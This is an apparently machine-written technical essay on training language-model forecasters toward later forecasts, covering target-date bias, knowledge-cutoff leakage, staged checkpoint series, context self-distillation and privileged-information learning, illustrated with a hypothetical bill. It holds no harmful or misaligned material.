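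Suppose the forecast for the bill is 0.30 on 1 September. A deal during the month, which has a one-in-five chance of happening, would raise it to 0.80 in a single day. Otherwise it falls a little each day to 0.175 by 1 October. These are the same values as in the earlier example, so the average forecast on 1 October is 0.30 and the September forecast was right.

Now suppose the developer takes the later forecast from the day with the largest price move. If there is a deal, that day's forecast is 0.80. If there is none, the largest of the small declines comes, on average, in the middle of the month, when the forecast is about 0.24. The average target is then 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.24, or about 0.35, so training raises a correct September forecast by about 0.05. Although the rule treats rises and falls alike, it biases the forecast upward here because good news arrives suddenly and bad news gradually.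 Keeping only the pairs with large revisions would be much worse, since every remaining target would be 0.80.

A rule that chooses the date using only past movements avoids this bias. If the developer records the later forecast on the day of the deal, or on 1 October if no deal has come by then, the average is again 0.30. This follows from the optional stopping theorem for martingales. The mid-month date caused the bias because choosing it required knowing that no deal would follow.

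Fixed dates are simpler. Tao and colleagues used every second day, and *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* spaces its dates two months apart when a company has given no expected closing date for a deal. The choice of end date can bias the sample. If the bill's market closes as soon as the bill passes, a two-day buffer before the close removes the 8 December forecast for any bill that passes on 9 December, but keeps it for bills that are still pending. As a result, slightly too few of the remaining forecasts for that date resolve yes. The developer can avoid this by counting the buffer back from the announced deadline, but then needs to check documents from the last few days for reports of the result.

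## Using models with earlier and later knowledge cutoffs

Filtering documents by date controls only what a model reads, and its weights still hold information from training. Suppose the training data run to the March after the bill passed. When asked to forecast as if it were 1 September, the model may recall the result and answer 0.97, then give the same answer for October and November. This chain has no revisions to learn from, and its first number is a recalled result instead of a forecast.

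Partial recall is harder to notice. If a vague memory of the result raises the September answer from 0.30 to 0.60, the answer still looks like a forecast. But training toward an October target of 0.45 made without that memory would then lower the answer instead of raising it.

Outcomes are no better as targets here. Lee and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to search or reason about an event it has memorized, so training on that event improves neither ability. More generally, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has seen an outcome in training, its answers cannot be used to measure how well it would have forecast without that knowledge. An accurate answer may come from skill or memory, and a poor one may come from imitating a weaker forecaster.

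### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, call this simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model that never saw the outcome. They tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models scored much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

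Human forecasters had similar Brier scores on the older and newer questions, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that greater difficulty doesn't explain why the models' average went from 0.11 to 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored worse, at 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

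Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect the problem. Models trained specifically to reason wrote explanations that were free of later facts 98.8% of the time, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of ordinary models (0.097 against 0.067 when both reasoned before answering). The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, the group that includes the bill, where it closed 33%.

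Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date also fails with economic data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters beyond its real cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time, though there were few of them. Removing identifying details doesn't reliably help either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter, from an earnings call with every name, number, place and date masked.

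*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could recall unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War. It recalled economic growth much less accurately, mixing the first published figures with later revisions. The paper also found suggestive evidence that later values influenced the model's estimates even when it was instructed to ignore them.

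Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, describe a check that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They give a model the same economic statistics and the same instruction to ignore later information, but change the stated date of the forecast from the real one to one well after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would give the same forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

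### Detecting remembered outcomes

The safest rule is to use only questions that open after the model's cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) applies this rule to each pairing of model and question, because models have different cutoffs. It also runs models without search, so any advantage on older questions must come from the weights.

Stated cutoffs are approximate. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 for Federal Reserve documents. The latest one they found was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

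They also show that random guessing is the wrong baseline when testing for memory of past outcomes. They gave models only a date and asked whether US growth was above 2% that quarter. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a strong quarter above a weak one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. General associations between dates and growth can produce such a score, so a test for memory has to compare models with ones whose training text predates the outcomes. Six of seven modern models clearly beat one such comparison model.

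*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a newer model's accuracy with that of archived forecasts, which earlier models from the same company made before the questions resolved. It looks for a jump in the newer model's relative accuracy at its knowledge cutoff. A steady difference in skill between the models cancels out, so a change exactly at the cutoff suggests that the newer model remembers outcomes. The paper reports such a jump for GPT-5.5 at its documented cutoff.

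### The staged design

These restrictions leave the newest models with the fewest usable questions. Older models have more, but they are less capable and lack recent background knowledge, as Lee and colleagues note. A staged design uses the difference in knowledge by training an earlier version of a model toward the forecasts of a later version.

1. Train a model on text up to 31 August and save a copy, called a checkpoint. Continue on September's text and save a second checkpoint, then on October's and save a third.

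2. Teach all three to follow instructions, using the same examples and making sure that none contains later facts.

3. Ask each checkpoint whether the bill will pass by 31 December, without giving it any news. Suppose they answer 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80.

4. Train the August checkpoint toward the September one's 0.45, or toward a mix of the later answers and the outcome.

5. Test it on questions that open after the latest information in any target.

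This training improves the model with the oldest knowledge. The newest checkpoint has no later one to learn from, so a developer who wants current forecasts must either give the trained August model recent news through search or find a way to transfer its improvement to a newer checkpoint.

No published experiment appears to have tested this design with staged knowledge cutoffs. The closest is *Learning from the Near Future* (2026), in which later checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run teach earlier ones. The best teacher was a checkpoint at an intermediate distance from the student, rather than the closest or strongest one. Checkpoints that were too close added little new, and distant ones differed too much from the student. These checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had, but not in how recent their knowledge of events is. With staged cutoffs, a distant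 checkpoint's training data may also include the outcome, which is another reason not to use a teacher too far ahead.

### Model series with yearly cutoffs

Several groups have built the necessary checkpoints, mostly to test whether language models can predict stock returns without knowing the future. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained two series of models: ChronoBERT, which fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT, which generates text. A larger version of ChronoGPT follows instructions. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained each yearly model from scratch. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one model on web text in date order and saved a checkpoint after each year of text.

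| Series | Parameters | Cutoffs | Method | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | Each continues from the last | 460 billion tokens for the first, 525 billion by the last |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million, later 1.55 billion | 1999–2024 | Each continues from the last | 21 billion tokens for the first small model |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | Each starts from scratch | About 100 billion tokens each; 2,000 GPU-hours per round |
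| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | One run in date order | 1 trillion tokens in total; 28,000 GPU-hours |

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes series of models with older cutoffs, including StoriesLM, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. It also mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that could nevertheless name the president in 1936. Misdated documents and instruction examples written by modern models can both cause such leaks. To avoid leaks from instruction examples, Yan and colleagues built about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year, using only words from that year's documents and a fixed list of connecting words.

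The evidence on how much a later cutoff helps in predicting stock returns is mixed. He and colleagues measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility. ChronoBERT reached 4.80, always using the previous year's checkpoint. Llama 3.1, which is over 50 times larger and had training data covering most of the test period, reached 4.90, but the difference was not statistically significant.

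Yan and colleagues did find an advantage for DatedGPT's 2024 checkpoint over the previous year's checkpoint when each rated news headlines as good or bad for a company. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher with the earlier checkpoint and 0.330 points higher with the later one. PIT-4B also did better with its 2024 checkpoint. But when Kelly and colleagues built monthly portfolios from PIT-4B's internal representation of the news, the yearly checkpoints did about as well as the final one. A later checkpoint's advantage seems to depend on the task and on how researchers extract the forecast.

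None of these papers tests the models on questions like the one about the bill, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards. Yearly cutoffs are also too far apart for short questions. If a question opens in September and closes in December, the earlier checkpoint has no training data from that autumn, and the later one's data may include the result. The existing series suit questions that stay open across at least one year-end. Shorter questions need monthly checkpoints, which a single training run in date order could produce with little added expense beyond storage.

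### Skill and knowledge

Later checkpoints tend to be more skilled as well as better informed. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared the instruction-following ChronoGPT models with a fixed competitor. On tasks mostly unrelated to recent events, the 1999 model won 12.59% of comparisons and the 2024 model won 16.79%.

When each checkpoint continues from the last, the later ones have had more training. PIT-4B has a second confound because its learning rate falls steadily through the second half of the run, which usually improves a model whatever text it trains on. DatedGPT gives each year's model the same amount of training, yet the average score on general benchmarks rises from 39.4 for 2013 to 41.8 for 2024, perhaps because the later web text is better.

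A developer can estimate how much of the difference in accuracy comes from skill by giving both checkpoints the same recent articles. Suppose the August and October checkpoints have Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.16 without news, and 0.15 and 0.14 with the news from September and October. About 0.01 of the original 0.05 gap then came from skill, and the rest from knowledge.

A later checkpoint's forecasts can still be good targets if it is also more skilled, but the result is harder to interpret, since the earlier checkpoint might have learned just as much from a better model that shared its cutoff. A later checkpoint that has become worse in some respect is a more serious problem. In the instruction-following ChronoGPT series, the checkpoints from 2010 to 2014 correctly name Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009, but every one from 2015 to 2024 names George W. Bush. A checkpoint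 that has lost old facts fails the requirement that the later forecast use all the earlier evidence.

### Thin data near the cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years, so a checkpoint saved soon afterwards was trained on only a small part of what the web will eventually contain about it. The 2008 and 2009 ChronoGPT checkpoints both name Bush as the president who took office in 2009, although the 2009 checkpoint's training data includes text from all of Obama's first year. Similarly, an October checkpoint may have learned little from October's news about a bill.

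If the checkpoint underreacts to all news equally, the damage is limited. In the earlier example, the right September forecast is 0.30, and the right November forecast is 0.80 for one bill in five and 0.175 for the rest. A checkpoint that moves only halfway from the September forecast to the November ones gives 0.55 and 0.2375, which still average 0.30. But if the September forecast was wrongly 0.40, moving halfway gives 0.60 and 0.2875, which average 0.35, so training removes only half the error.

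Uneven coverage is worse. A deal to pass a bill makes headlines, while a bill that is running out of time may get no coverage. If the checkpoint's forecasts fully reflect the deals but only half of the decline, they are 0.80 with a deal and 0.2375 without one. Their weighted average is 0.35, so training raises a correct forecast by 0.05.

Yan and colleagues find a checkpoint's effective cutoff by measuring how well it predicts the wording of dated headlines. Its predictions get steadily worse for headlines from after its training data end. A developer could use the same test to find when coverage becomes thin before the data end, then treat that date as the cutoff. Thin coverage also affects tests of the trained model. A model has an advantage on questions about periods it knows well, even when it doesn't know the particular outcome, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. This advantage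 fades as the questions move further past the model's training data.

### When the later checkpoint knows the outcome

If the teacher's training data run past the date the bill passed, its 0.99 is a memorized outcome. Using it as the target brings back the full noise of outcomes and adds memory errors, which are unlikely to balance out. Suppose 30% of bills pass, and the teacher has memorized all of those results but none of the failures. If it gives 0.99 to the bills that passed and 0.20 to those that failed, its average answer is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.20, or about 0.44, compared with an actual pass rate of 0.30. When the result is available, the developer should use it directly as the target.

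Dropping the questions that resolved before the teacher's cutoff creates another bias. If a third of the successful bills pass by 31 October, removing them leaves 20 successes among every 90 remaining bills, a rate of 22%. A well-calibrated teacher would forecast about 0.22 on average for those bills, and training would pull the August checkpoint down toward 0.22. Keeping the resolved bills with a target of 1 restores the average to 0.30.

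### Learning the period's events

Even with perfect targets, training can teach the earlier checkpoint what happened instead of how to forecast, because thousands of targets about September and October together reveal a lot about the events of those months. If the targets for every bill backed by one party leader fall sharply, the August checkpoint can learn that the leader lost influence that autumn, so its cutoff is no longer really 31 August. It will then forecast other bills from those months better without getting any better at judging a bill's chances from the evidence available on 1 September.

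A model that learned only facts from training improves on questions from the training period but not on later ones. The invented Brier scores below compare such a checkpoint with one that learned a general forecasting skill.

| Questions | Before training | Facts only | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training, September–October | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Held out, September–October | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
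| Opened the following January or later | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A random split would test on the second row, where both models improve and the one that learned facts looks slightly better. A split by time tests on the third row, which shows the difference between them. The boundary has to fall after the latest information in any target, which may be much later than the student's own cutoff. If some targets are outcomes from December, testing should start in January. *Time-R1* (2025) keeps this kind of boundary when training a model with a 2023 cutoff to predict the dates of events. It trains on real news from January to July 2024 but only on synthetic data for August 2024 to February 2025.

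Questions from different periods may differ in difficulty, so the developer should use the same later questions to score the model before and after training, then compare the gains across periods. Recent facts can also help for a while, since knowing who leads the legislature in October is still useful in January. Testing on questions from several later dates helps separate this effect from improved forecasting skill. A gain that shrinks from January to June probably came from fresh knowledge, while one that persists is better evidence of skill. The developer can measure the facts the model picked up more directly by asking the trained and untrained checkpoints about autumn events that appeared in none of the training questions and comparing their answers.

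A single later period may still resemble the training period. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then fails in a recession. The yearly series allow a broader check, despite their small size. A developer can train the 2016 checkpoint on targets from 2017 and test it on 2018. The developer can then repeat the procedure with the 2018 checkpoint, using targets from 2019 and testing on the pandemic year of 2020.

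## Distilling forecasts written with later news in the prompt

Training a later checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and the later checkpoint usually differs from the earlier one in skill as well as knowledge. A developer can avoid both problems by using the same model as teacher and student and putting the later news only in the teacher's prompt. In the bill example, the teacher forecasts 0.45 with September's articles added to its prompt, and training moves the student's forecast from 0.30 toward 0.45.

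Distilling forecasts written with later news in the prompt is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to respond as it would with a given text in its prompt, even when that text is absent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the method. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) presented it as a general way for a model to absorb instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning.

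Distillation can train an instruction fully into the student's weights when the instruction is the same in every prompt, but it can't do this with later news, because the news differs from bill to bill and the September evidence doesn't determine it. The student can learn at most the average of the teacher's forecasts for bills that look alike in September.

### Building the two prompts

1. Choose questions whose later news falls after the model's knowledge cutoff. Otherwise the student may already remember it.

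2. Give the student the question and the articles up to 1 September.

3. Give the teacher everything in the student's prompt, plus the articles up to a later date fixed in advance.

4. Ask the teacher for its probability given all the evidence in its prompt. Run it several times and store the answers.

5. Train the student toward the stored answers. After training, use only the student's kind of prompt.

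Step 4 asks for the teacher's current probability because, if the teacher is calibrated, that probability already averages to the right forecast for 1 September. Asking instead what the right forecast would have been on that date requires the teacher to set aside what it has just read, and instructions to ignore later knowledge work poorly. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) raises a related concern about mathematics. Its method has a model work out the idea behind a known solution and then trains on that idea, but the paper acknowledges that ideas found in hindsight may be unsuitable targets for a model that has only the problem.

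### Matching the number, the rationale or the tokens

The simplest method is to train the student to match only the teacher's final number, here 0.45. The student reasons, writes a forecast *f* and gets a reward of −(*f* − 0.45)². It never sees the teacher's text, so it cannot copy later facts from it. But the reward is a single number for a whole page of reasoning, so it doesn't identify which step went wrong.

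A written rationale carries more information. The developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the teacher's analysis, including which evidence it relied on. But the teacher's analysis will contain sentences like "the committee approved the bill on 20 September", and the student would learn to assert events it has no way of knowing. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* reports that marking the extra information as secret and telling the model never to mention it did not work. Deleting the sentences that mention later events isn't enough either, because a teacher that has read about the deal may dwell on the sponsor's negotiating skill, which doesn't look like a leak. Li and colleagues point out that forecasting has no single correct line of reasoning to check a rationale against, whereas a reader can check each step of a mathematical argument.

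Rationale matching has nevertheless worked in forecasting numerical series such as electricity use. In *STRIDE*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) showed a large language model, the teacher, the later values of each training series and related events, and had it write an analysis. A student with 4 billion parameters learned to write a similar analysis from the earlier values alone, and a numerical forecaster, Chronos-2.0, took the student's internal representation as input. On five datasets similar to the training data, the average error was 0.615, compared with 0.765 for Chronos-2.0 alone, on a scale that adjusts for how hard each series is to predict. On five less similar datasets, it was 0.724, compared with 0.778. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of showing the teacher later values, because the teacher was also far more capable than the student and the numerical forecaster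 also trained on the true later values.

Fine-tuning on rationales can also damage other abilities. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) combined 11,868 records of a model searching and forecasting with 38,132 general search records, because training on forecasts alone could break the student model's ability to use tools.

The third option is to match token probabilities along the student's own text. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced it for mathematics, with a verified solution as the teacher's extra information. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student as it currently is, so the student gets corrections on sentences it would actually write. The student writes an answer of *N* tokens from its own prompt, and the loss for that answer is

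L = (1/*N*) Σₙ KL( *T*ₙ ‖ *S*ₙ )

Here *S*ₙ is the student's distribution over the *n*th token, given its prompt and the text so far. *T*ₙ is the teacher's distribution for the same position, given the same text and a prompt that includes the later news. The teacher only scores the student's text. A stop-gradient blocks gradients from flowing through *T*ₙ.

Suppose the student has generated "the committee is" and gives "unlikely" a probability of 0.7 and "likely" 0.3. The teacher, whose prompt includes news of the vote, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence at that position is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3), or about 0.79, and training the student to reduce it makes "likely" more probable. The divergence is close to zero at positions where the news makes no difference.

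Many implementations cap the terms in this sum so that a few words cannot dominate training. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets the cap at 0.05 for each possible token. For forecasts, that cap could train the model in the wrong direction. The term for "likely" is 0.99, so the cap replaces it with a constant, which has no effect on the weights. The term for "unlikely" is negative, so the cap leaves it unchanged, and minimising it raises the probability of "unlikely". Scaling down large updates, instead of capping the loss, limits their size without reversing them.

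Token matching also has the drawback of teaching the student the spread of the teacher's forecasts instead of their average. Suppose the teacher writes 80% for one bill in five and 17.5% for the rest. The loss is lowest when the student writes 80% a fifth of the time and 17.5% otherwise. Its answers average 30%, which is right, but a single answer has an expected Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for a steady 30%. The median of several answers would usually be 17.5%, which is too low, although it improves the score to about 0.23. A developer can average many answers, or use token matching for the reasoning and squared error for the number.

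### How much later news to include

If the teacher's prompt includes the news that the bill passed, its forecast will be about 1. This is nearly the same target as the outcome label, which the developer already had, and it is just as noisy. If the news stops at the committee vote on 20 September, the teacher's forecast is 0.45, which allows for the ways the bill could still fail. With no later news, the target is the student's own forecast of 0.30, so the student has nothing to learn from it.

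Showing the teacher less later news makes the target less noisy, but it also leaves more of the model's own error in the target, because the teacher and the student are the same model. Suppose the right September forecast is 0.30, but the model gives 0.40 and weighs later news correctly from that starting point. The committee vote is equally likely to go either way. After a favourable vote, October's news is equally likely to be good or bad. After an unfavourable vote, nothing more happens before November. The table shows the teacher's forecasts for many such bills.

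| Later evidence in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's forecasts | Average | Scatter (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| News to 1 October | 0.56 or 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| News to 1 November | 0.86, 0.22 or 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| The outcome | 1 or 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

One round of training with the news to 1 October would barely correct the error, while using the news to 1 November would remove about 40% of it. If the developer then recomputes the teacher's forecasts with the newly trained weights and repeats the process, the student moves from 0.36 to 0.34, 0.32 and 0.31. If the teacher keeps its original weights, as is common in self-distillation, the student would stay at 0.36 however long training ran. Updating the teacher brings back the risk that its forecasts and the student's drift away from the truth together, so some targets should still be real outcomes.

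*SD-Search* (2026), which applies self-distillation to models that search for answers, warns against showing the teacher the whole record of a completed search. A teacher that can read the answer in its prompt has no reason to search, so the student learns to search less. A forecaster could learn the same thing from a teacher that already has October's articles. Applying the loss only to the reasoning that follows the student's searches would reduce this risk. A separate danger is that the student copies the teacher's confidence without having the evidence behind it.

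### Limiting the teacher in mathematics

Two studies from 2026 measured how much a teacher should see, both using competition mathematics and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the worked solution appeared in the teacher's prompt but always included the final answer. With the smallest model, it tested fractions of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On one set of problems, showing half the reasoning gave the best accuracy, 57.44%, only slightly better than the 57.20% from showing all of it. The full solution worked better for easy problems, and the answer alone worked better for hard ones.

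Adjusting the fraction during training helped more. A small network chose the fraction for several updates at a time, and its reward depended on how much the student improved afterwards. This raised accuracy to 59.17%, while choosing the fraction at random lowered it to 54.94%. Rewarding the network only for immediate improvement gave 52.22%, the lowest of all the policies. Over three sets of problems, the full method beat ordinary self-distillation by 0.95, 2.05 and 2.33 percentage points for the three model sizes.

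Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, rewrote the solution instead of cutting it. They gave the teacher the full solution, the name of a useful method, a general way of framing the problem, the problem's category, or only the final answer. The best short hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 8-billion one, but the full solution was best for the smallest model. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, against 657 for the full solutions. Full solutions also caused the largest initial disagreement between teacher and student at every model size, so a large disagreement doesn't show that the teacher is good.

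Neither study tests the choice that matters most for the bill. In mathematics, a student could in principle work out everything its teacher knows, because the problem determines the answer, whereas the September evidence does not determine whether the bill passes. Even the most restricted teacher in Han and colleagues saw the final answer, which for the bill would be the outcome. The short hints may transfer better. A forecasting teacher could read "the committee's timetable was decisive" in place of the October articles, although a hint chosen in hindsight would still reveal something about what happened.

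It is also unclear how much of the gain in mathematics comes from the extra information. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) disputes that the information explains the gain and calls such teachers "thinking switches". In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, only the teacher ran in a mode meant for long reasoning, so the student may partly have learned to reason in that style. A developer can check for this in forecasting by training a second student with a teacher whose extra articles all date from before 1 September, since later news could not explain any improvement in that student.

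### Teachers with later data in other fields

*A Predictive Approach To Enhance Time-Series Forecasting* (Gunasekaran, Kembay and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest in design, called Future-Guided Learning. One network learns an easier task closer to the event, then serves as a frozen teacher for a second network that must predict further ahead. The second network's loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropy against the actual result and KL divergence from the teacher's forecast, much like training on a target that mixes the outcome with a later forecast.

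They first applied the method to epilepsy. The teacher learned to detect seizures in recordings of brain activity, and the student learned to predict them from recordings that ended at least five minutes before the seizure. Across 12 patients, the average chance that the student ranked a pre-seizure recording above an ordinary one rose from 0.58 without the teacher to 0.84 with it. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline, because for two patients the network trained without a teacher scored 0.27 and 0.12, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Without those two patients, the averages are 0.66 and 0.82. The researchers also tuned the weight on the teacher separately for each patient and describe no validation data for this, which may have inflated the result. On a second dataset, which had no recordings of seizures, they used teachers trained on other people and dogs, and the score rose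 from 0.78 to 0.85.

The second application is a cleaner test of later forecasts as targets. It used a chaotic series, generated by the Mackey–Glass equation, that is hard to predict far ahead. The teacher predicted one step ahead and the student 2 to 15 steps. With the possible values divided into 25 ranges, the average squared error was 4.09 for a network trained on the actual values, 3.64 for one trained only on the teacher's forecasts and 3.56 for one trained on an equal mix. Training only on the teacher's forecasts beat training on the actual values at 13 of the 14 forecast distances. With 50 ranges, the mix lowered the error from 28.34 to 11.68, but most of that difference comes from one distance at which the baseline run failed. Without that distance, the errors are 15.5 and 11.9.

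These results support using a better-informed forecast as a target while keeping some weight on the outcome. They are weaker evidence when the extra information is news. The Mackey–Glass series follows a fixed equation, so its past contains much of what the student needs, while a bill's passage can depend on a deal that nobody could have foreseen. The teachers were also separate networks that had learned their own task from real results, but a language model that teaches itself has no such independent source of accuracy.

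*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the self-teaching arrangement. Before attempting a task, a language model writes down the mistakes it might make. After the attempt, the same model is given a prompt containing the finished attempt, the correct answer and notes on any errors, and it scores the earlier text token by token. Training moves the earlier predictions toward this later assessment, as a small addition to the usual training on success and failure.

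Adding this step to GRPO raised average accuracy in mathematics from 46.2% to 56.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 55.1% to 64.6% for one with 9 billion. The benefit was largest where ordinary rewards gave little signal. A 2-billion-parameter model failed every attempt in 98% of its groups, so GRPO had almost nothing to compare, and the model's success rate ended at 0%. With the added step it reached 60.6%. Similarly, a forecaster could list on 1 September what might stop the bill, then learn from a teacher that knows what stopped it. However, the researchers measured task success, not whether the predicted mistakes occurred as often as the model expected. A model's own mistakes also recur from task to task, which makes them easier to anticipate than political events.

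In *Bridging the Information Gap* (2026), Le, Gao and colleagues used hindsight to train a student model to predict whether new customers on Keeta, an e-commerce platform, would buy again within 30 days of their first purchase. The student received only a customer's activity before that purchase, while the teacher also received the activity from those 30 days. A language model summarised the customer's behaviour before and after the purchase, then reconciled the two summaries by identifying which early signs had proved informative.

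The gains were small. The chance of ranking a returning customer above one who did not return was 0.6335 for the basic system, 0.6362 with summaries and self-distillation but no later data, and 0.6396 for the full method. Adding hindsight therefore raised the score by about 0.003, roughly the standard deviation between runs. Two rows meant to show the effect of removing components are identical to the results of other methods, so they provide no separate evidence. In a four-week live test, the full method scored 0.6297 and the existing system scored 0.6270.

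Hindsight may have added so little because the teacher's extra 30 days of data cover the same 30 days that define the outcome, so the answer was already in its input. When the researchers let the network route customers through different transfer paths, it mainly used two, one for customers who had bought again and one for those who hadn't. In the bill example, the equivalent teacher would read news up to 31 December.

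### The gap in news forecasting

No published study appears to have trained a model's weights on its own news forecasts in this way. *WorldReasoner* has an agent collect evidence and reconstruct the causes of an event after it resolves. This material could serve as a teacher's context, but *WorldReasoner* uses it to grade forecasts.

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on real events. After a question resolves, a language model analyses it again with the later evidence and compares the new analysis with its original forecast. It then records general lessons, such as which signs it overlooked or trusted too much, in a written memory that it consults on later questions. The method improved accuracy and calibration for both models tested, on both question sets. The weights never changed, so the experiment shows that hindsight contains lessons that apply to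 new questions, but not that distillation would transfer them.

A teacher with later news in its prompt may not use that news well. On one set of questions, Chang and colleagues also found that a model's average Brier score was 0.150 with the evidence available beforehand and 0.109 with evidence from after the resolution, although a model that can look up the answer should score close to zero. They suggest that analysing a question in retrospect can itself make probabilities overconfident. A developer should therefore score the teacher on resolved questions before training on its forecasts.

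## What a student without the later news cannot learn

Suppose the teacher passes that check. In the earlier example, forecasts for bills at 0.30 in September moved to either 0.80 or 0.175 by November, and the expected Brier score fell from 0.21 to 0.1475. All of that improvement came from news that arrived between the two dates. The best expected score the September evidence allows is 0.21, so a student that sees only that evidence cannot reach 0.1475. The student can still learn to read the September evidence better, which helps whenever its forecasts for such bills average something other than 0.30.

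### Privileged information

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed training a learner with extra information about each example, such as a teacher's explanations, comments and comparisons, that will not be available at test time. They called this privileged information. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a presentation based on their paper, lists cases in which the information comes from the future. A model that predicts the result of a year's treatment from a patient's current symptoms could also train on the symptoms at three, six and nine months. A model that predicts whether an exchange rate will rise could also train on the rates that followed.

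In theory, a teacher can help a student learn faster. The argument starts from the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with a boundary. When no boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the method must also estimate each example's slack, a number that measures how far the example falls on the wrong side. If a teacher supplied the slacks, the learner would have only the boundary left to estimate. Its error would then shrink in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, so a thousand examples could reduce the error as much as a million would at the slower rate.

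No real teacher knows the slacks, so Vapnik and Vashist's method estimates them from the privileged information. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) showed that a related method learns much faster if the privileged information meets certain conditions.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues combined the idea with distillation in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015). A teacher model learns to predict the label from the privileged information, and the student trains toward a mix of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels. This is close to training a September forecast toward a mix of a later forecast and the outcome. They argue that the student gains if the teacher's task is simple enough to learn from few examples, if the teacher's remaining error is small, and if the student learns faster from probabilities than from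 labels. They assume the last condition rather than prove it, reasoning that a probability carries more information than a yes or no. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the 1/*n* rate, with the same caveat that it holds only under certain conditions.

Forecasters should not expect a speed-up on that scale. In the bill example, a student trained on calibrated November forecasts needs less than a third as many questions as one trained on outcomes to reach the same precision, but the error shrinks at the same rate with either target as questions are added. The rate would improve only if all bills that looked alike in September had the same November forecast, which would mean the news in between had made no difference.

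### When the extra information helps

Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four simulations that show what a student can and cannot learn from a better-informed teacher. Each simulation used 200 training examples of 50 input numbers each. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 new examples.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true distance from the boundary, where noise had corrupted the labels | 96% | 88% | 95% |
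| The student's inputs with the noise removed | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three inputs that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three inputs that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

Later news often resembles the noise-free inputs in the second row. It reveals facts that the September evidence obscured, and the student gains almost nothing because it can't tell from that evidence in which direction the noise distorted it. The teacher is more useful when it shows which parts of the September evidence to rely on. If the committee's timetable repeatedly decides the outcome of bills, the student can learn to use it, as in the third row. But if a different factor decides each bill, the student may learn nothing even though every factor was in its prompt, as in the fourth row.

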